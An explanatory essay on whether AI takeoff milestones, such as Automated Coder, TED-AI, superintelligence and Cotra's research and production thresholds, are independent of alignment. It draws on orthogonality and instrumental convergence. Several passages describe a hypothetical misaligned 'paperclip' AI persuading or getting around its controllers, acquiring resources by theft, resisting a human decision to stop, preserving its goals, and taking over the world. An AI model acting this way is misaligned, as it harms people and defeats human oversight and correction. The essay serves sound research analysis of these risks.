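# Whether the milestones of AI takeoff depend on whether the AI is aligned

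## What are the milestones of AI takeoff, and what would it mean for them to be independent of alignment?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating a substantial part of AI research to far exceeding human ability. AI systems can do AI research, and better systems do it faster, so each advance can shorten the wait for the next. Takeoff might last months if this feedback loop is strong, but it might last decades or stall if the loop is weak. Forecasters call the pace of this process takeoff speed and distinguish it from timelines. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, an introductory text from a French AI safety centre, uses "timelines" for when transformative AI might arrive (AI whose effect on the world rivals that of the industrial revolution) and "takeoff speed" for what happens after that.

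Forecasters make takeoff measurable by picking milestones, which are stated thresholds such as the full automation of coding at an AI company. Forecasting takeoff speed then means estimating the calendar time between milestones.

A system at the end of takeoff might pursue what its makers intended and help build a utopia, while an equally capable system might pursue an arbitrary goal that nobody chose and reshape as much of the universe as it can reach to serve that goal. One thesis is that takeoff passes the same milestones in both cases, although the time between them may differ. This is nearly a truism on one reading and probably false on another, so it helps to look at some actual milestones before deciding what the thesis claims.

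### The milestones

The classic definition of takeoff speed, from philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is based on how long a machine takes to get from roughly human level to far beyond the combined intellectual power of present-day humanity. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) uses a similar scale with two labels, "hard" for minutes to days and "soft" for anything much more gradual.

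Both ends of Bostrom's window are hard to define. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do), calls the two terms "very slippery" in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, and adds that it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without naming feats it could achieve in the real world. The near end is just as difficult, because "human-level AI" could be read as either of two milestones with very different forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a single survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of human labour. The window is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper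 from Google DeepMind, is named after its two ends, artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence.

Other forecasters have added milestones between the first and last, and written a test for each. One such set comes from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
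| Automated Coder (AC) | Do all the coding at an AI company, in place of its entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Match the best human researcher in research taste and fully automate AI research |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Beat the company's best researcher by twice the margin by which that person beats the median researcher |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Do virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as top human experts |
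| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Beat the best humans by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

"Research taste" is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. It separates the Automated Coder, which carries out experiments quickly, from the superhuman AI researcher, which also chooses them well.

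The tests behind the ladder are more concrete than the one-line definitions. A TED-AI, for example, is a system that could fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States if someone dropped it into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. Even "twice the margin" has an exact meaning. Imagine drawing endlessly many people from the process that produced the company's researchers. Find the percentile at which the AI would fall among them, and convert that percentile into a number of standard deviations above the median, *s*. The superintelligent AI researcher arrives when

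*s*(AI) − *s*(top human) = 2 × [*s*(top human) − *s*(median human)].

The median is zero, so the condition is *s*(AI) = 3 × *s*(top human). If the best researcher were 2.5 standard deviations above the median, the AI would have to be 7.5 above it, a level about one person in thirty trillion would reach. Nobody could check this by sampling people. The condition still works as a definition, but the group has to estimate from other evidence when an AI would meet it.

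Cotra bases her milestones on a different thought experiment, from another post on Planned Obsolescence. She imagines removing all the humans from a sector of the economy and considers what would happen to its output. In farming today the loss would be 100 per cent, since tractors and combine harvesters do not plant or harvest by themselves. A sector reaches *adequacy* when the loss first falls below 100 per cent and the machines can barely keep production going alone. It reaches *parity* when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the humans. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the humans would raise productivity, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders a computer.

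Cotra applies these thresholds to two domains that she expects to set the pace for all others. One is AI research. The other is AI production, which covers everything physical that AI needs: chips, the factories that make them, the equipment inside those factories, power plants and so on. The result is a grid of six milestones:

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AIs alone make some progress in AI research | AIs and robots alone keep some production going |
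| Parity | Research would lose more without AIs than without humans | Production would lose more without AIs than without humans |
| Supremacy | Research would go faster without humans | Production would rise without humans |

She thought AI agents had probably not reached research adequacy when she wrote. She expected them to reach it within a couple of years, with parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. She also warned that adequacy could go unnoticed, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

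The AI Futures Project's tests concern what a system could do if given the chance, while Cotra's production milestones also depend on how many robots exist and where they are. This is because she thinks the last stretch would mainly involve deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Self-sufficient AI comes somewhere along that stretch. Cotra and Lee describe it in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* as AI that could keep growing its own population if every human died.

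### Different endpoints, different speeds

Forecasters start and end takeoff at different milestones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a company might pace its AI development, measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to TED-AI and adopts the AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.5 years at full speed. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) starts later, at the superhuman AI researcher, and continues to superintelligence and beyond. Eli Lifland, who worked on the AI Futures Model, gives a 30 per cent chance that getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence takes under a year and a 60 per cent chance that it takes under three.

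Tom Davidson, then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, showed in 2023 how much the choice of milestones matters. He gave his own probabilities for how long two periods would last, each running from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. The first period is based on tasks across the world economy, and the second only on tasks in AI research. The probabilities are conditional on human-level AI arriving by 2100.

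| Takeoff lasts less than | World economy, 20% to 100% | AI research, 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

Davidson's probability of a takeoff lasting under a year is two and a half times as high in one column as in the other, though his beliefs about the technology are the same in both. He expected AI research to be easier to automate than the economy at large. By the time AI could do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would already be doing more than 20 per cent of AI research, and the feedback loop would be well under way. Measuring takeoff from that point leaves out the slow beginning. Davidson described his probabilities as still in flux, and they are now three years old, so the comparison between the columns is more informative than any single entry.

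Forecasters also disagree about what takeoff speed should measure. Davidson's windows concern what AI *could* do, whether or not anyone lets it. Sarma held that takeoff speed is the rate at which AI systems' own intelligence changes, and that it is a mistake to equate it with the speed of upheaval in the world around them. Cotra now prefers to measure how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, happen in each calendar year. On the fast view she describes, software could advance rapidly for months while batteries and spacecraft hardly improve, and then centuries' worth of inventions could arrive in months or even days. The same history would therefore have a different takeoff speed depending on the measure.

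Anyone who says that a misaligned takeoff would be faster or slower than an aligned one therefore has to name the endpoints first. The effect also has to be large to show up against the existing uncertainty. In the AI Futures Project's model, getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes one year with Daniel Kokotajlo's parameter values. It takes 1.75 years if the rate at which AIs improve at research taste is lowered from 3.0 to 2.1, the value his colleague Lifland uses. Changing that one parameter adds nine months without any change in assumptions about the AI's goals.

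### What "aligned" means

Gan defines alignment as "making models pursue the goals their developers intend". Sarma's definition is broader: an AI has value alignment if its actions are consistent with human values. An AI that faithfully serves a cruel developer is aligned by Gan's definition but not by Sarma's. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which classifies the possible outcomes of transformative AI for humanity, sets an even stricter standard, requiring an aligned AI's objective to be fully compatible with the welfare of humankind. The paper counts an AI as misaligned if it is powerful and pursues goals different from those of humans, even if it is neither hostile nor conscious.

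Part of the field uses "alignment" more narrowly. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one conception, "takeover avoidance", on which a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The concern in that literature is AIs that hide long-term objectives from humans. An assistant that pads its answers or gives up early on dull work would hardly count as misaligned in this sense, though it fails to do what its developers intend.

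A broad sense of "aligned" is enough for discussing milestones. An AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers or humanity intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. The narrower senses matter when the answer depends on *how* misaligned the AI is.

### Fixed thresholds and variable gaps

Some notation makes the thesis precise. Let *C*(*t*) be the capability of the most capable AI at date *t*, and let *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on be the thresholds in rising order. For example, *c*₁ might be the Automated Coder and *c*₂ the superhuman AI researcher. Let *T*ₙ be the first date at which *C*(*t*) reaches *c*ₙ, so the gap between the first two milestones is *T*₂ − *T*₁. Let *A* be the alignment status of the AI, which for the moment is either "aligned" or "misaligned".

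The thesis has two halves. The thresholds *c*₁, *c*₂, … are the same whatever *A* is. The dates *T*₁, *T*₂, … may depend on *A*, and so may the gaps between them. (A single scale of capability is a simplification. Cotra's grid really needs two, one for research and one for production, but the same notation works for each.)

People often summarise this as "takeoff milestones are orthogonal to alignment". The word "orthogonal" can express at least three claims, some much stronger than others.

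*Definitional independence* means that a milestone's definition doesn't refer to the AI's goals. To tell whether *c*₂ has been passed, one needs to know *C*(*t*) but nothing about *A*. The TED-AI test appears to meet this condition, since it counts the jobs a system could automate, whatever the system's goals. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues deliberately choose this kind of definition, defining AGI by "measurable task performance rather than autonomous goal-pursuit". Cotra's most advanced milestone also concerns what AI systems are able to do, not what they want. She writes that once AI production reaches supremacy, taking over the world would be trivial for AI systems "if they wanted to".

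Whoever defines a milestone can choose whether it has this kind of independence. "AI to which a careful company would hand over its research" could also serve as a milestone, but it would depend on alignment, since a careful company would want to know the AI's goals. Definitional independence also leaves open whether both aligned and misaligned AI could reach the milestone.

That further claim is *attainability*: both an aligned and a misaligned system could reach the milestone, and both would have reason to. In the notation, *T*₂ has some real chance of being finite whatever the value of *A*. This makes the thesis a claim about minds and incentives, and it could be wrong. Perhaps nobody can build a very capable system with certain goals. Some goals may give an AI no reason to become more capable, or developers may reliably catch misaligned systems and shut them down before the next threshold.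 Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, bears on the first of these doubts. Despite the shared word, it is about which minds are possible and does not mention milestones or dates.

*Statistical independence* is the strongest of the three. It holds if learning when milestones are reached tells you nothing about whether the AI is aligned, and the reverse:

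P(*A* | *T*₁, *T*₂, …) = P(*A*).

The thesis does not need statistical independence, and its second half, which allows the gaps between milestones to vary with alignment, conflicts with it. If gaps differ between aligned and misaligned takeoffs, then the length of a gap is evidence about alignment, so the two are not statistically independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts at even odds, and that the gap between two milestones is under a year in 60 per cent of misaligned takeoffs and 30 per cent of aligned ones. Seeing a gap of under a year should then raise the observer's probability of misalignment from one half to two thirds (0.30 ÷ 0.45).

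Dates and alignment could be correlated even if the AI's goals had no effect on the pace of research. A hurried company might produce both short gaps between milestones and careless alignment work, and short gaps might themselves leave too little time to get alignment right. The AI Futures Project's simulations contain a common cause of this general kind, though it doesn't involve alignment. Some of the same underlying facts make superhuman coding arrive early and takeoff go fast. One quantity in the simulations is how much faster each doubling of AI's boost to research would be than the one before if only research taste were improving. This speed-up is at least as strong as the group's older *AI 2027* model assumed in 17 per cent of all runs, and in 35 per cent of the runs where superhuman coding arrives in 2027. If such facts also made alignment harder, early dates would be evidence that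 alignment was less likely, even though no AI had hurried or delayed anything because of its goals.

For the same reason, the thesis is different from the claim that the *difficulty* of alignment has nothing to do with takeoff speed. The difficulty of the engineering problem doesn't determine whether a particular system is aligned, because someone may solve a hard problem in time.

### Alignment status along the way

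Alignment comes in degrees, so treating *A* as a single switch is convenient but misdescribes takeoff. One system might do everything asked of it except tedious work. Another might work hard and honestly on everything but the design of its successor, and a third might fake its cooperation throughout. All three are misaligned in the broad sense, but there is no reason to expect them to lengthen or shorten the gaps between milestones by the same amount.

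Alignment status can also change from one generation of AI to the next. Gan assumes that a more capable model is more likely to pursue goals its developers did not intend, so within a single takeoff the early systems may be aligned and the later ones not. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes a path on which an AI's goals are well aligned at first and become misaligned later. It is therefore more accurate to give each milestone its own status, with *A*₁ for the system that first reaches *c*₁ and *A*₂ for the system that first reaches *c*₂. Five milestones with two possible values each give 32 possible histories, and the status stays the same throughout in only two of them, "the aligned takeoff" and "the misaligned takeoff".

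Indexing the status also shows which systems' alignment would affect the gaps. The systems that work on reaching *c*₂ are mostly those that have already reached *c*₁, so the gap *T*₂ − *T*₁ should depend mainly on *A*₁ and on what the humans in charge decide, and much less on *A*₂. A fast, cooperative takeoff could still produce a misaligned superintelligence if the systems that built it sincerely tried to give it the right goals but failed.

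### An assumption without an author

The thesis does not seem to have an original statement that others cite. The closest early text is a 2017 note by Sarma, which separates the speed of takeoff from its effects on the world and treats alignment as a further assumption. Sarma argues that if the first self-improving systems have the right goals, a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one, because more intelligent systems would act with more information and skill. Sarma measures takeoff speed on the same scale whatever the AI's goals are, which is the first half of the thesis, but does not ask whether the goals might change the speed. Davidson came closer to the second half in 2023, when he gave separate expectations for how quickly AI's economic impact would grow with aligned and unaligned human-level AI.

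Forecasters often assume, without arguing for it, that AI would reach the milestones whether or not it is aligned. *The Economics of p(doom)* lays out a tree of outcomes in which transformative AI arrives before the split between aligned and misaligned goals, so its arrival is the same in both cases. The AI Futures Project's list of what drives the gap between the Automated Coder and the superhuman AI researcher includes how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AIs' research taste is at the start, and how quickly it improves, but not whether the AIs want the research to succeed.

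Gan's model has the assumption in an equation. Capability *F* runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI, every value in between counts as a milestone, and capability grows at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε.

Here *K* is the company's computing power, *x* is the share of it that goes to capability research, ε measures how strongly research speed responds to computing power, and φ is the research productivity of an AI with capability *F*. In Gan's main scenario, φ rises tenfold between the two ends. A company can delay the milestones by shifting computing power from capability research to safety research. One rule Gan studies allows a delay of up to twelve months for every milestone, which would lengthen an 18-month takeoff to 30 months. Gan models misalignment as a monthly risk that humans irreversibly lose control. Until that happens, a misaligned AI in the model does research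 exactly as fast as an aligned one of the same capability, because φ depends only on *F*.

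## Why would an aligned and a misaligned AI pass the same thresholds?

Gan's equation assumes more than the thesis needs, since the thesis lets aligned and misaligned AIs work at different speeds and holds only that both would pass the same thresholds. The case for this weaker claim draws on two older ideas in the philosophy of AI. Both concern *final goals*, which are things an agent wants for their own sake. An agent wants its *instrumental goals* only as means to something else. The argument goes like this:

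1. **Definition.** The milestones depend on what a system can do, and their definitions don't mention what it wants.
2. **Orthogonality.** A system's ability doesn't fix its final goals, so either an aligned or a misaligned system could have the ability that a milestone requires.
3. **Convergence.** More intelligence, energy and matter help with almost any final goal, so a system that wants to build a utopia and a system with an arbitrary goal both have reason to get more of them.
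4. **Conclusion.** Both systems therefore pass the same thresholds, and the outcomes differ in what the systems use their ability for.

### Orthogonality

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at every point. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for good plans can serve any goal, so a brilliant planner might want to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allowed some exceptions near the edges. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

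The milestones require only skill at finding means to ends, so a misaligned AI could pass them. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is morally right and then want to do it, in which case misaligned systems would become rarer at each successive milestone, and perhaps none would reach the last. Bostrom's answer is compatible with there being moral facts. An agent could be superb at finding means to ends but lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts fully, or it could grasp them and have a stronger desire that overrides them. A TED-AI would have to write moral philosophy as well as the best philosophers do, but it could do so without acting on anything it wrote.

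A bigger limitation is that a mind might be possible even though nobody could build it. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower thesis that partly addresses this problem. He argued first that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal can exist, both as idealised mathematical agents and as physically possible machines. He then argued that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with any goal, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly.

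None of this establishes how likely an AI is to be aligned or misaligned, and training may make some goals far more likely than others. But both kinds of system can still be able to reach the thresholds even if one is much more likely to be built, as long as neither is practically ruled out.

### Instrumental convergence

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is an early statement of the convergence premise. It argues that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

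His standard example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk based on the paper, he explained that such a robot has a strong reason to improve its own algorithms, because each improvement benefits all its future play. It would also seek space, time, free energy and matter, since having more of them makes almost any goal easier to achieve. He doubted that developers could prevent self-improvement by locking a system out of its own code. A capable system would treat the lock as a problem to solve, and might build a second agent to run the computations it couldn't run itself.

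Bostrom named the idea instrumental convergence and stated it more cautiously. He argued that some means would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: survival, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people file tax returns without any urge to, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with many of their other goals.

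Three items on Bostrom's list correspond closely to the milestones. Cognitive enhancement moves a system from Automated Coder towards superintelligence, while technology and resources move an economy through Cotra's production milestones. Survival and stable goals are less directly relevant, because a system with neither can still pass a threshold before it disappears or its goals change.

### The same route with two different goals

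Two worlds could differ only in the final goal of the first Automated Coder. In one world the goal is human flourishing, and in the other it is to make as many paperclips as possible, the stock example of an arbitrary goal.

At first, neither system can do much for its goal. Each runs on a company's computers and writes code for AI experiments. The flourishing system works hard because its developers asked it to and because more capable AI could do more about disease and poverty. The paperclip system works hard because a more capable AI that shared its goal could make vastly more paperclips, and because the company would soon replace a coder that did poor work. (It might worry that its successor would not care about paperclips, a complication discussed later.) The experiments are much the same in both worlds, and so is the test for the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher.

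Both systems then have reason to become expert in more fields. The flourishing system needs medicine, economics and a good understanding of what people want, and the paperclip system needs metallurgy and logistics. As long as people control the factories, the paperclip system also needs law, politics and psychology to persuade those people or get around them.

A TED-AI has to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though, and some of those tasks may be useless for making paperclips. Bostrom noted that an agent has no general reason to seek kinds of intelligence that don't help with its goals, so a paperclip system might never become a great literary critic. This is probably a minor problem for the thesis, because a system that learns well enough to run a global industry could likely learn literary criticism quickly. The AI Futures Project's test also gives it three months to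 prepare for the jobs it has to automate.

In the industrial stage, both systems have a use for power plants, chip factories, mines and robots. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) mentions solar and fusion energy as the kind of technology that such systems would develop. Each world passes Cotra's thresholds for AI production as machines take over more of the work, and the two economies would use many of the same machines at this point.

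The systems may acquire all this very differently. Omohundro lists ways to get resources that belong to someone else, ranging from trade through manipulation and theft to murder. The flourishing system would have to stay near the start of that list, while the paperclip system would not be limited in this way. But Cotra's milestones measure what the machines can produce, not how anyone came to own them.

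Both systems might eventually expand into space. Bostrom described how launching one working self-replicating probe could be enough to colonise much of the observable universe. He expected a superintelligence without rivals to do this under an extremely wide range of final goals, producing a sphere of infrastructure that grows at some fraction of the speed of light. An aligned AI would use the matter inside the sphere to support people and whatever they value, while a misaligned one would turn it into, for example, paperclips.

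### Which premise supports which claim

The definition premise gives definitional independence by itself, and would do so even if every superintelligence turned out to be benevolent.

Attainability is not enough without the other two premises. Orthogonality supports the claim that both kinds of system could reach a milestone, and convergence supports the claim that both would have reason to. But the conclusion stated above is too strong, because a system can have a reason to become more capable and still fail if people shut it down or the chips run out. The premises only support the claim that both kinds of system could pass the same thresholds and would have reason to try.

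Convergence also explains little early in takeoff. An AI company wants an Automated Coder whatever the AI's goals are, and the company pays for the computing power and chooses the training. Even a system with no desires could pass this milestone. An AI's own reasons for pursuing a milestone start to matter when AIs decide what to work on, which probably happens later, as they take over research management and then industry.

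None of the premises implies that takeoff milestones are statistically independent of alignment. Convergence implies that the flourishing system and the paperclip system both have a reason to acquire energy, but one may acquire it sooner because it has a stronger reason or fewer scruples. Orthogonality implies that both combinations of ability and goal are possible, but we can't infer from it whether one is more common after a fast takeoff.

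### Do most goals really favour self-improvement?

Convergence has attracted the most detailed criticism of the three premises. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow pointed out that it conflates the claim that more intelligence or resources would be useful to *have* with the claim that it would be rational to *pursue* them. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one because the attempt takes years and will probably fail. If an AI's only goal were to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, redesigning its own mind first would be irrational because it would delay the delivery.

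Gallow then tested the second claim with a model. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. Every way the world might turn out, *W*, gets a number *D*(*W*) for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. If *P*ᴬ(*W*) is the probability of *W* given that Sia performs act *A*, the expected utility of *A* is

Σ *D*(*W*) × *P*ᴬ(*W*),

with the sum running over all the possible worlds. Sia chooses the act with the highest total. To represent ignorance about Sia's goals, Gallow treated the values of *D* as independent random draws that are symmetric around the same average. He proved that for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If the acts are "improve my own mind" and "don't", the odds are even.

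Gallow found some biases when Sia has more than two options or makes a series of choices. She favours acts that leave less to chance. If the values of *D* follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to the square root of Σ *P*ᴬ(*W*)². An act with a certain outcome therefore has twice the spread of an act with four equally likely outcomes. Acts with a wider spread are more often the best option (and more often the worst). Gallow thought this might make Sia slightly less likely to choose self-improvement, because she can't know in advance what a more intelligent version of herself would choose.

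Sia also favours choices that leave more choices open. Suppose she sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and her tastes are random, the first prize is her favourite one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten. Gallow found that in many decisions she has a third bias, towards keeping her present desires. He found no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources.

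These results would badly weaken the convergence premise if they applied to real AIs. One reply is that even if Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans, far more plans might begin with self-improvement than without it. A commenter on a draft of the paper argued that most random goals would make control over the future valuable, so most agents would gain power early and use it later. Gallow answered that he was "not at all confident" about what would happen in the commenter's example, though he stood by his proof. In another reply, he described two opposing biases. Early steps that open up more choices belong to more plans, but those plans also leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger. The model therefore neither confirms nor refutes convergence in such cases.

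Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gave a partial defence of convergence. He also assumed an agent with random goals, but compared the *sets* of outcomes it could bring about from different positions. Suppose position A lets the agent bring about every outcome that position B does, and some others. The extra options can't lower the value of the agent's best option, and they might raise it. Tarsney proved that a random agent is therefore more likely to choose A than B. If A extends the agent's reach in every direction, the agent chooses A with probability 1, and will accept a small enough risk to get it.

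Tarsney argued that cognitive self-improvement often fits the first description, at least when it is free. An agent that learns something new can always act as if it hadn't, so it loses no options. Money, energy and computing power nearly fit the second, although he admitted that treating them as useful for *every* end is a considerable idealisation.

Gallow and Tarsney differ partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow's possible worlds include a record of what Sia chose. A world where she calculates pi after an upgrade therefore differs from one where she calculates the same digits without it, and each gets its own random value. Under this assumption, no position offers every outcome that a rival position offers. In Tarsney's model, different routes can lead to the same final outcome, and the agent cares only about the outcome.

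Which description is better depends on the goals that real systems have. Gallow himself said that anyone objecting to his argument should target how he spread probabilities over desires. He assigned Sia's values at random over very detailed histories, so Sia has as much reason to care about the route as about the result. Developers are unlikely to train an AI to care that way. The paperclip system values a paperclip equally whether or not it upgraded itself first. The flourishing system may care somewhat about the route, because people do, but it also cares a great deal about results such as cured diseases. Convergence is therefore more plausible for these two systems than Gallow's even odds suggest.

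The argument still has gaps, because real choices usually open some options and close off others, so neither position contains everything the other offers. Tarsney showed that no notion of power that works as a convergent goal can rank every pair of options. He found convergence more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. Bostrom also singled out an extreme case, expecting an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly if it has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence.

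Convergence is thus most reliable near the end of takeoff. Near the beginning, companies' own ambitions lead aligned and misaligned AIs to pass the same thresholds. The thesis has the least support somewhere in between, when AIs have begun to make the important decisions but none is close to overwhelming power.

Another criticism concerns goal preservation, an item on Bostrom's list that the thesis doesn't need. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. (Gallow, by contrast, thought goal preservation was the most plausible item on the list.) If an AI switched from making paperclips to making staples halfway through takeoff, it would still want energy and matter, so the milestones wouldn't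 change.

### Goals that would stop a system early

Some goals give an AI little or no reason to pursue the later milestones. Gallow's example is an agent that only wants to end its own existence and can do so immediately. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the goals of using as few resources as possible and of being as unintelligent as possible. A system with such a goal would be misaligned if nobody intended it to have that goal, and it would not reach the later milestones itself.

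One system stopping would not stop takeoff, though, because the dates *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on depend on the most capable AI anywhere. If a company trained an Automated Coder that kept trying to delete itself, it would presumably discard that system and train another. Developers therefore filter out many self-limiting goals for as long as they control training. A self-limiting AI could stop takeoff only if every competitor stopped too, or if it had enough power to hold them all back.

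Goals that need very little are harder to classify. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips might still have a use for a galaxy because, as Bostrom pointed out, it can never be quite certain that it has made them correctly. If it maximises the probability of success and is 99.9 per cent sure, it has a reason to build better instruments to reach 99.99 per cent, and then to keep going, as long as checking uses up nothing it cares about and it has nothing better to do. An AI that is content with 99 per cent can stop. Whether a modest goal leads to modest behaviour thus depends on how the AI treats the remaining doubt. It also depends on what the AI would give up by checking, which is why the AI with the milk should skip the extra checks.

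Bostrom similarly argued that an AI that cares only about a small region of space, such as its home planet, could still use resources from elsewhere to defend that region and to calculate better ways of arranging it.

An aligned AI could also reach a point where it has enough resources, since humans might flourish with those of one solar system and see little benefit in a second. It might become superintelligent while working to cure diseases, then build much less than the paperclip system would. Limited goals like these are more likely to keep an AI from reaching the industrial milestones than the cognitive ones, because a superintelligence can be useful to people who don't want to fill the galaxy with machines.

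Even an AI with no rivals could have reasons not to develop some technologies. Bostrom's list includes technologies that it would never use, that would take too many resources, or that might threaten its own stability. It may also have a final value that forbids a technology, or have made a binding promise not to develop it. All of these reasons could apply to an aligned or a misaligned AI, but an AI that serves people would inherit those people's objections.

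Deference to humans is the most important exception. AI safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith contrasts this with what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a "Sovereign", an aligned AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so people could safely let it "optimize all the future galaxies" without further human input. If the flourishing system acts on its own judgement, it is a Sovereign and has much the same reasons as the paperclip system to keep gaining ability.

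A corrigible system gains ability only while people want it to. If they decide that a TED-AI is enough and enforce that decision everywhere, the aligned takeoff ends early and *T* for superintelligence is infinite. The paperclip system would have no reason of its own to respect such a decision, and would have a reason to resist it if it could.

Alignment can therefore affect how many thresholds the world passes and when. The milestones are still attainable, because people *might* tell a corrigible system to continue. But whether an aligned AI would have reason to reach them then depends on what people want, and we can't infer that from instrumental convergence.

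### Is the thesis trivial?

A sceptic could say that this proves very little, because milestones that forecasters chose to leave out goals will be the same for every goal. Gallow made a similar complaint about power. If we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, it is useful by definition, so the claim that it would be useful to any agent is easy to establish but "for that very reason" uninteresting.

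The charge is fair against definitional independence, which follows from how the forecasters wrote their definitions, but not against attainability, which facts about minds could make false. For example, if great intelligence always brought benevolence, no misaligned AI would ever reach superintelligence, even if the definition were neutral.

Neutral definitions are also useful because they let people who disagree about alignment forecast the same events. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists expected arrival dates for transformative AI from 2027 to 2047, drawn from sources as different as the *AI 2027* scenario, the forecasting site Metaculus and a survey of AI researchers. The paper can list these dates together because it defines the threshold by performance. Unaided machines must be able to do every economically valuable task better than humans, which would fully automate human labour "if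 implemented".

A shared threshold also helps to locate a disagreement. Let *T* be the date of superintelligence. Then

P(misaligned superintelligence by 2035) = P(*T* ≤ 2035) × P(misaligned | *T* ≤ 2035).

The second factor is conditional on the date, so the equation holds even if dates and alignment are correlated. Take three forecasters with invented numbers:

| | Superintelligence by 2035 | Misaligned, if it arrives by then | Misaligned superintelligence by 2035 |
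|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Ben | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Chloe | 80% | 25% | 20% |

Ana and Ben agree about the date, but their estimates of the danger differ tenfold, so evidence about the speed of AI progress alone would not explain their dispute. Ana and Chloe give the same overall risk for different reasons, and news that progress had slowed would change their estimates by different amounts. If the milestone were instead "AI that a careful company would trust with its research", Ana and Ben would have to argue about alignment before they could compare dates.

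## Do some milestones quietly assume an aligned AI?

Some milestones that forecasters and companies actually use come close to "AI that a careful company would trust with its research." We can find them by imagining two AIs with the same abilities but different goals. If one could pass a milestone that the other fails, the milestone lacks definitional independence.

Milestones about what an AI can do mostly meet this condition. Others concern whether people would rely on the AI, whether it works under human direction, or how much the world economy produces. The AI's goals can affect all of these.

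### Ability

The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence by which remote jobs an AI could automate and how far it would surpass the best humans at them. If the flourishing system and the paperclip system had the same abilities, either both would meet this definition or neither would.

But "able" could mean either that the AI would succeed if it tried or that an employer could get the AI to succeed. An AI might know how to run a hospital's payroll but steal the money. It could do the job on the first reading but not on the second, because the hospital would never get its staff paid. Only the first reading makes the milestone independent of the AI's goals. That reading also fits the test better, since the test's terms include resources and time to prepare but nothing about anybody managing the AI.

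The group's tests also limit how much computing power the AI may use. A TED-AI must be able to do any tenth of the jobs at once with half of the country's AI computing power. A superhuman AI researcher gets 1 per cent of its company's computing power for choosing and interpreting experiments. These limits exclude systems that could do the work only with an unreasonable amount of computing power, and they apply equally to aligned and misaligned AIs.

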